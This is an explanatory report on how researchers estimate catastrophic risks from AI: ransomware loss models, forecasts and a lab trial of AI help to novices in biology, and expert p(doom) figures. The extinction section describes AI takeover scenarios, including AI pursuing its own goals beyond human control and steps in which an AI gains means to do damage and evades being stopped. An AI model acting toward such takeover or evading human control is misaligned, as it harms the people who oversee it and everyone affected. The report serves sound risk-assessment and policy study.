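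SaferAI's models can account for some of this progress, because a user can raise the test score. But the highest setting represents an AI system that solves the hardest tasks in the two tests, so the models can't distinguish a system that barely solves them from one that is far better. SaferAI's team accept that relying on two tests is probably the models' main limitation, and they are working on adding simulated networks. These measure the chance of completing a whole chain, so nobody has to multiply guesses about the steps. With only ten attempts, the measurement is still rough, because 3 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

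The other inputs also go out of date. The team used surveys by the security company Sophos, in which the average ransom payment for companies of all sizes fell from $2 million to $1 million in a year. Access to AI also changes, and AISI found that models anyone can download were less far behind the best ones than in 2025, when they trailed by 6 to 10 months.

Records of how often criminals attack would help test the estimates. In SaferAI's results, the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any scenario. The reasons Claude gave included a higher risk of being caught. If AI leads existing criminals to attack much more often, that result will need revising.

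Defenders can also adopt AI or improve their security in other ways. SaferAI's models leave out these responses because the team expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That reason weakens the longer an estimate stays in use, since defenders have more time to catch up.

### Comparing defences

The models are more useful for comparing defences, because an error in the number of criminals affects every option equally, as with the reactor safeguards. Suppose one defence cuts the chance of a step from 60% to 30%, and another cuts the chance of a different step from 90% to 72%. The first reduces losses by half and the second by a fifth, whether the total is $9 million or $1.75 billion. The ranking could still be wrong if either defence's effect is misjudged, or if attackers switch to a route the model leaves out.

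Researchers can also use the models to estimate how much the results would improve with better data. In the ransomware model, the chance of success has the widest range of the four factors, with a high estimate 34 times the low one. If researchers narrowed that ratio to 4, the ratio of high to low for the total would fall from about 200 to about 65. That would be a large improvement, but it would still leave many decisions unclear, so a single study is unlikely to make the total usable.

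Finding the steps where AI helps attackers most is harder. The ranking of steps varied between SaferAI's scenarios and depended mostly on Claude's estimates, some of which gave attackers a lower chance of succeeding at a step with AI than without it. Records of real attacks would be better evidence. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used the same MITRE catalogue to sort AI-assisted attacks that Anthropic had investigated. Such records can show which steps attackers use AI for, but calculating success rates would also require a count of failed attempts. The patterns in the paper suggest that technical sophistication may be a poor measure of how dangerous attackers are, and SaferAI's scenarios classify attackers by something close to it.

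## Epidemics caused with AI help: expert forecasts checked by a laboratory trial

No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic with an infectious virus, with or without AI, so estimates of this risk rest almost entirely on expert judgment. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, informed people still disagree about how worried to be because no attack on that scale has happened. But a laboratory trial can measure one part of the risk, how much AI helps beginners. In 2025, forecasters predicted the result of such a trial, and they later re-estimated the risk of an outbreak after seeing the result.

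### From 0.3% to 1.5%

The largest study of expert opinion on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. It also asked for conditional estimates, which give the likelihood of an event if something else is true. The conditions included 13 capabilities that AI might gain.

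| Assumption | Yearly likelihood, median specialist |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The second and third rows seem inconsistent. AI that let half of all non-experts make an influenza virus would be much closer to causing an epidemic than AI that did well on a test, yet the specialists gave it the lower figure. They may have read the test result as a sign of rapid AI progress in general, or the gap may be noise. Either way, the estimates are too rough to show which ability is more dangerous.

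The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare AI with virologists on the test. OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team by April 2025. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. If the specialists' conditional estimate was right, the yearly risk was already 1.5%.

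Nobody will be able to check that figure soon. The chance that 2028 passes without such an epidemic is 99.7% if the true likelihood is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. A year without one would therefore be almost no evidence for either likelihood over the other.

This makes overconfidence, a common fault in expert judgement, hard to correct. Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow, so the truth falls outside their 90% ranges more than 1 time in 10. Murray and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with the question format they used for their cyberattack specialists, but a better format can't show whether the answers are right. Jackson and colleagues add that few people know both AI and the field at risk, and that groups of experts disagree so much that even their baseline is uncertain.

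### Turning a test result into a likelihood

The institute's specialists went straight from an AI ability to the likelihood of an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, broke the same judgement into steps. His report for GovAI covers a single scenario, in which one person or a group of up to five makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. For each of three groups (biologists with laboratory doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and other people), he multiplies five quantities:

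yearly likelihood = people × share able to make the virus × share not stopped × share who try that year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.

A sixth quantity, the number of deaths, turns the likelihood into an expected yearly loss.

A test result changes the second quantity. Suppose a trial showed that an AI system enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus. Righetti would then raise the share of that group who are able from 1% to 11% and make smaller changes for the other groups. In his scenario, he also assumes that AI can help write attack plans that specialists judge satisfactory, and he doubles the rate at which people in the two less expert groups try.

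| | Without this AI (90% range) | With it (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly likelihood of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of able people grows elevenfold, but the likelihood grows only about sevenfold because most of the additional people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try than biologists. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own inputs. The median likelihood based on their inputs rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

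These results are similar to the institute's 0.3% and 1.5%, but they aren't independent confirmation, because Righetti took some of his evidence from the institute's survey. The two estimates also cover different events, since he includes smaller epidemics but only counts those caused by lone attackers.

The weakest input is the share of people who would try. To estimate it, Righetti looked for reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to suggest how often attempts would occur. Past attempts with chemical, biological and similar weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year. Assassination attempts on American presidents suggested about 0.1 per million people. Forecasters who estimated the rate for graduates directly gave figures from below 0.01 to 100. Righetti gave the reference classes more weight and settled on 0.03, with a range of 0.003 to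 0.3.

Public records may also miss most attempts. Known incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States imply about one attempt every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that the true figure was more than ten a year. Terrorists' use of a given weapon also rises and falls over time, so a long-run average may be wrong for any particular year.

An error in this input would move both likelihoods in the same direction, so the sevenfold increase is more reliable than either likelihood. But the increase depends on a trial result that Righetti assumed, because nobody had run a large enough trial when he wrote.

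### A trial with 153 beginners

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that a confident answer about this risk requires both a sound account of how AI could increase it and a robust way to test that account. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested the account that worries people most, that AI could give beginners practical skills they would otherwise lack, a gain researchers call "uplift". Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer.

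The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on harmless tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus. Graders didn't know who had used AI. The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

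Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut beginners' success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If the true rates were 4% without AI and 10% with it, a result like this would be unusual but possible. A trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

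The same counts are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario is just outside this range, and it concerns influenza, which is harder to make than the virus in the trial. The AI models of mid-2025 therefore probably didn't give beginners that much help, at least within eight weeks. But a much smaller rise would also matter. Righetti assumes that only 1% of graduates can make such a virus now, so a rise of 2 points would triple their number. The trial had almost no chance of detecting a change that small.

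Other results from the trial lean slightly towards uplift. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of its members completed the easiest core task, compared with 55% of the others. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these comparisons are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones.

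*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. The trial also shows how hard it is to calculate the likelihood of completing a series of tasks from the success rate for each one. Multiplying the success rates of the three core tasks would predict that about one participant would complete them all without AI and one or two would with it, but the actual numbers were five and four. The same people tended to succeed at several tasks, partly because they could attempt one of the tasks only after passing another.

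### What the trial leaves open

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published the lessons Righetti drew from the trial he helped to lead. He doesn't know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, so a determined person with more time might get more out of the same models. But the researchers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to set one up without being caught. Participants who used AI more were not more successful, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

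The trial also covers only beginners. AI might increase the danger more by helping trained scientists do something new. Righetti expects this to be much harder to test, because trained teams are hard to recruit and it is difficult to define success at original research.

The newest models in the trial date from August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. Righetti wants a new trial about every six months, and Active Site says it will repeat its own, but no repeat with newer models appears to have been published by December 2026. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies released four leading models while the participants were working.

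### Forecasts of the trial

Before the laboratory trial's results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists predicted them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median forecasts with the results.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
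| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' predictions were closest to both success rates, and the virologists' were furthest. Of the 15 people with the most accurate forecasts across a dozen questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity specialists and none were virologists.

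It would be easy to conclude that forecasting skill is worth more than knowledge of the subject. But the virologists' main error was to overestimate how well beginners would do without any help. Their forecasts implied that AI would multiply success by 1.3, which is closer to the trial's result than the superforecasters' doubling, and close to the 1.42 from the combined analysis. For the danger from AI, the ratio is at least as important as the starting level. (A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual virologists believed.)

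The groups were also small, and with 17 virologists, the differences between them and the other forecasters weren't statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, though, the three groups stayed in the same order in more than 75% of the samples. All the questions concerned one trial, so anyone who correctly guessed that the tasks would be hard would have scored well on most of them. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters had also given lower figures than biorisk specialists for most catastrophic biological risks in a 2022 tournament. The trial is some evidence that superforecasters judge such questions better, but only for the part of the risk that a laboratory can measure.

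In the first survey, specialists expected AI to take at least five more years to match top virologists on a test, but it had already done so or was about to. In the second, they expected AI to help beginners much more than it did. They underestimated what the models knew and overestimated how much beginners could use that knowledge, so the two surveys don't show that specialists are generally too alarmed or too relaxed about AI.

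### The outbreak estimates afterwards

The same forecasters had also estimated the likelihood that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. Their median estimate was 0.3%. A quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had forecast the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

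Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what they would estimate if a repeat of the trial in 2026 gave various results. If 5% of the beginners with AI succeeded, the median outbreak estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% if 25% succeeded and to 1.3% if half did. These answers roughly fit the assumption that a third of the 0.3% grows in proportion to beginners' success, while the rest, from accidents and people who already have the skills, stays the same. That assumption is reasonable, and it means a disappointing result for AI shouldn't bring the estimate close to zero.

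The forecasters seem to have changed their minds too little after the trial. They had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, but only 5% did. Their answers to conditional questions implied that a shortfall of that size should more than halve their risk estimates, but the median estimate fell by only a third, and nearly half of the forecasters didn't change theirs. The comparison isn't exact, because the conditional questions were about a later trial.

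The answers to the conditional questions were also much closer together in the second round. Parry and colleagues suggest that this was due to the trial and to forecasters seeing one another's forecasts. Only the trial is a reason to think that the new answers are more accurate, because people who see a group's median often move towards it whether or not it is right. The trial also couldn't provide evidence about how many people would attempt an attack, which is where Righetti found the greatest uncertainty.

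### Why the baseline was still 0.3%

The first panel had put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. The second panel gave its first estimates in August 2025 or later, at least four months after o3 had reached that level, and its median was still 0.3%. Someone who believed the first panel's estimate, and then learned only that AI had matched top virologists, should have put the risk at 1.5%.

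The wording of the questions doesn't explain the difference, because the second question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer than 100,000 people but did at least $1 trillion of damage, which should have made the estimates higher. The choice of participants may explain some of it. The first panel's figures are medians for specialists, while 30 of the 77 people on the second panel were superforecasters, although the superforecasters on the first panel had given similar answers to the specialists. Opinions also varied so widely that a different set of people could easily have had a median several times higher or lower.

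The second panel may also have had information beyond the fact that the condition was true. By then people had used o3 for months without any known disaster, and AI companies had been building filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. The first panel expected safeguards to cancel most of the added risk, although its 0.4% figure also assumed that the law would require DNA orders to be screened.

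A less flattering possible explanation is that people asked a "what if" question may start from their usual estimate and raise it to show that the news would be bad, then stop doing so once the imagined situation becomes normal. The second panel's answers fit this explanation too. Its members expected about a quarter of the beginners with AI to succeed in 2025, and said that such a result in 2026 would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%, but they gave 0.3% when asked for the risk outright. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right. Asking the first panel's members again after telling them about o3 would help, because the people and the wording would be the same.

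### Choosing safeguards

A conditional estimate can guide a decision if it leads to the same choice at every plausible baseline. Suppose AI has enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and an epidemic would cost $1 trillion. By the first panel's median estimates, safeguards would cut the yearly likelihood of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, avoiding an average of $8.5 billion in losses a year.

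That value depends on the baseline of 0.3%. If the safeguards remove the same fraction of the risk whatever its size, the value is proportional to the baseline.

| Baseline yearly likelihood | Average yearly value of the safeguards |
|---|---|
| 0.005% (bottom of the second panel's middle half) | $0.14 billion |
| 0.3% (median) | $8.5 billion |
| 1% (top of the middle half) | $28 billion |

Safeguards that cost $100 million a year would be worth having at any of these baselines. If they cost $1 billion a year, the forecasters' estimates don't show whether they would be worth having, and more surveys of the same kind probably wouldn't either. Better information about how many people attempt such attacks would help more, and Righetti thinks governments with access to private records are best placed to get it.

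The calculation also assumes that AI already has the ability in question, so a company or regulator has to decide what evidence would show this. A test score is quick to obtain, but when AI reached the score that was supposed to raise the risk fivefold, the median forecast did not change. A trial with real people takes months, but it is closer to the harm. The forecasters also said in advance how much various results would change their minds, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

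Righetti therefore argues in the METR post that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters also take months to develop. He thinks releasing a model between trials may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten the safeguards later. That doesn't apply to a model that anyone can download, because the company can't recall the copies after a bad result.

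## Human extinction from AI: estimates that cannot be checked, and their use in policy

A laboratory trial could test part of the reasoning behind the epidemic forecasts, but no trial can do that for forecasts of human extinction from AI. If AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to check whether they were right. Researchers still estimate the probability of extinction, often called "p(doom)", and politicians and campaigners cite these estimates when they argue about restricting AI. The estimates range from practically zero to more than 10%.

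### How far apart the estimates are

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most thorough attempt at such estimates in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters estimated how likely various dangers to humanity were, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

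The two groups disagreed most about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports the spread of their answers. This essay by two Princeton computer scientists is the best-known attack on such estimates.

| | A quarter gave less than | Median | A quarter gave more than |
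|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly changed either side's views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody would soon find out who was right about 2100. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were about the long run.

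Some prominent researchers gave much higher figures in 2026. In September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). According to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), the estimate covers ten years and describes a future without proper safeguards, and Hubinger considers current risks low.

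In November, Paul Christiano gave a series of lectures in Toronto. He helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. He began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for the first part of that period. A third estimate, from an interview, concerns what AI could do rather than what it would do (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

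| Source | Event | Period | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | AI kills all but 5,000 people or fewer | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Median AI specialist, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 3% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takes over | Next year | About 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takes over | Three years | "High risk" |
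| Christiano, 2026 | AI exists that could overthrow the government | One year | 1 in 3 |

Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no longer stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but this is different from everyone dying, so his 10% can't be compared directly with Hubinger's estimate.

The estimates also cover different periods. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, Hubinger's figure comes to about 1% a year over ten years, while the specialists' median comes to about 0.04% a year to 2100 and the superforecasters' to 0.005%. Some of the increase since 2022 may be a reasonable response to rapid progress in AI. But journalists seek out people with striking opinions, so these statements show how high the estimates go, not what a typical researcher believes.

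### The forecasts that have come due

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on mathematics, general knowledge and reading tests. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

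| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had also guessed too low in an earlier experiment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. The forecasts from superforecasters at the company Hypermind were the furthest below the actual results. They were still too low in the second year, after machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

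Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the specialists were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. This overall result gives little reason to think the specialists are closer to the truth about extinction. The institute also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of extinction. That finding is weak evidence, because a test of 38 questions, several of them closely related, could easily miss a modest correlation.

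An extinction estimate also depends on much more than the speed of progress. Superforecasters who gave low figures stressed how hard it would be to kill people in remote places, and how little an AI would gain by it. Test scores don't bear on either point. In a follow-up survey, participants assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Their median estimates for extinction by 2100 from any cause, not just AI, were then 1% for superforecasters and 6% for specialists. Both groups had already given the same medians without that assumption, so the answers don't show how much anyone's estimate would change if progress were faster.

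### No past cases and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by arguing that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't enough. They then go through the ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

A forecaster can base an estimate on similar past events, as a car insurer does. The insurer must choose a reference class, such as drivers in the same city, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction, the choice can change the estimate completely. Mammal species last very roughly a million years, which implies a chance of about 0.007% that humans will die out by 2100. But every other human species alive 100,000 years ago has since disappeared, which suggests poor prospects for any species that meets a more capable one. Neither comparison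 involves a machine that people built, and forecasters have no agreed way to choose between them.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a difference of degree. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, has pointed out that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, belonged to broader classes such as failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. Forecasters can make an estimate from each of several classes and compare the results, but for extinction the results differ widely.

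Having more past cases doesn't necessarily make an estimate more reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, which become steadily less frequent as the number of deaths rises. Extending that trend line to an attack that kills everyone gives a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years. The data cover about three factors of ten in the number of deaths, and the line has to be extended over another seven. If it bends down very slightly, the estimated chance could be 1,000 times lower.

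A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never watched an asteroid cause a mass extinction, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests everywhere. This works because an asteroid follows known physical laws. For AI, the closest equivalent is a set of calculations of how much computing power would match a human brain, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that these don't address whether people would lose control of the resulting system.

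That leaves judgement as the basis for an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants gave and found no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. One suggestion was that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everybody. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Both possibilities are worth considering, but neither gives a reason to estimate the risk at 0.38% rather than 3%.

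### Testing forecasters on rare events

A good track record could justify trusting a forecaster's estimate even if the forecaster can't explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could justify such trust for very small probabilities, and they support this with a calculation.

Forecasters usually receive a score for each question. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier rule, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower Brier score is better. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and forecaster F always gives the true probability p. Forecaster G also gives p, except when p is below a floor ε, here 1%, in which case G gives ε.

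F is only slightly better. Its average advantage is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier rule, while both sets of scores vary a great deal from question to question. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that showing G is worse would take about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, with the logarithmic rule, and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, with the Brier rule.

However, they assume that F and G forecast different events, so one of them may simply get easier questions. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever p is at least 1%, and that source of luck disappears. For a question with p below ε, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic rule is

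p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≈ p ln(p/ε) − p + ε.

Averaged over all values of p from 0 to ε, this comes to ε/4. Only a share ε of the questions fall in that range, so the average advantage over all questions is ε²/4. The variance of the difference between the two scores is also about ε²/4. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the total advantage must be about 1.645 standard deviations, so the number of questions is

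N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000.

Under the Brier rule, the average advantage is ε³/3 and the variance ε⁴/3, which gives

N ≈ 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1/ε² ≈ 81,000.

Either rule therefore requires about 100,000 questions, at least a thousand times fewer than in the original argument. That is still impractical, since someone answering ten questions a day would need 27 years. Even then, only about 1,000 of the questions would concern events with a true probability below 1%. About five of those events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten, and the comparison would depend entirely on that difference.

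Asking only about rare events would take far fewer questions. If every true probability lay between 0 and 1%, about 1,000 questions would be enough, which is a large but feasible test. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such overestimates undetectable, though a test for a floor of 0.01% would take 100 times as many questions. A more basic difficulty is that skill at one kind of question needn't carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe it. Similarly, passing a test on rare floods and rare diseases would give little reason to trust someone's forecasts about AI.

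Another obstacle is that the tournament's main questions run to 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* calls for tournaments that hold people accountable for short-range accuracy while experimenting with ways to advance long-range debates. The institute tried one such method, reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what others will say. It reports that the participants who did best at this gave lower estimates of extinction risk.

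Reciprocal scoring has worked in trials on subjects such as the effects of Covid policies. On these subjects, effort brings people closer to the truth, so the truth is a good guess at what other hard-working people will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds for extinction, where more effort turns up little new evidence. If they are right, it is unclear why skill at guessing other people's opinions should matter much.

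### Averages that differ ninefold

When estimates disagree, people often average them. If four forecasters give 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean (their sum divided by four) is 2.8%, but the geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is 0.3%.

The highest figure almost entirely determines the arithmetic mean. If the last forecaster said 20% instead of 10%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 5.3%, while the geometric mean would rise only slightly. If the first forecaster said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would stay at 2.8% and the geometric mean would fall to 0.1%.

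In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (2022) used this difference to argue that people who worry about AI overestimate the danger. Bates started from a widely used model in which six steps must all happen before an out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's future even if some people survive. In a survey, 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened and AI as capable as people had been invented.

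| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such AI | 97.2% |
| Safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately tells the AI to do something catastrophic | 62.5% |
| The AI gets the means to do great damage | 85.1% |
| The damage grows until humanity permanently loses power | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
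| All six | 18.7% |

(The third step is there because Bates wanted to leave out deliberate misuse.)

Bates had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times, instead of multiplying the averages. A single low answer makes the product low, however high the others are, because no probability exceeds 100%. Most of the products were below 3%, while a few were above 50%. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the products, calculated from odds instead of probabilities. Their arithmetic mean was 9.6%.

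Readers objected that the six answers aren't independent. If one person gives 10% for every step and another gives 90%, their totals are 0.0001% and 53%, with an arithmetic mean of 27%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 1.6%. Mixing had a similar effect in the survey, where keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%.

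The steps can also be linked, like the tasks in the laboratory trial. titotal gives the example of the political forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 multiplied six 50% chances to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. His result, 2%, was far too low.

The estimate also depends on how the model frames the question. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance, its probability is 26%. The probability rises to 74% if avoiding catastrophe requires six things to go right, each with an 80% chance. Bates examined only a model of the first kind.

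The arithmetic mean is usually the right average for making decisions. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. Over many such cases, the bad event would occur about 5% of the time, and an insurer that set premiums by the geometric mean, 0.3%, would collect about a sixteenth of what it paid out. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining several people's noisy guesses at the same quantity. Nobody knows whether the disagreement over AI is this kind of noise or a real division between two views of the world, so it is unclear which average to use.

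Bates's case for looking at the whole spread still holds despite these objections. If the risk is probably small but may be very large, finding out which is valuable. The survey results suggest that the fifth step, in which people fail to stop the AI, may be a good place to look. The 14 self-described experts gave it a 76% chance, compared with 57% for the whole sample. The two sets of averages were much closer on the other steps.

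### What happens when people read the figures

In 2023 the institute asked 912 American college graduates about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. It then asked again, this time giving examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asking for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

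Psychologists call this anchoring, which means that people who are unsure of a number stay close to one they have just seen. Being asked for a percentage makes people think of figures between 1 and 100, while being asked for odds makes them think of lotteries. At least one of the public's two answers must be wrong by an enormous factor. An employee of the institute, answering questions about the tournament, expected the wording to have much less effect on specialists, who mostly had settled views, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it. If the effect on specialists were half as strong as on the public, measured on a logarithmic scale, asking for odds instead of a percentage would lower their estimate from 3% to about 0.004%.

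Published medians can also anchor later forecasts. The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the tournament's medians to influence later forecasters in the same way, especially those rewarded for predicting one another's estimates. Estimates may then converge without new evidence, as the epidemic forecasts may partly have done.

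Who answers also matters. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The movement has long promoted work on extinction risks. About half of the specialists dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause.

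Selection can also work in the other direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. Either way, these samples don't represent AI researchers in general, and even a representative sample would not reveal the true risk.

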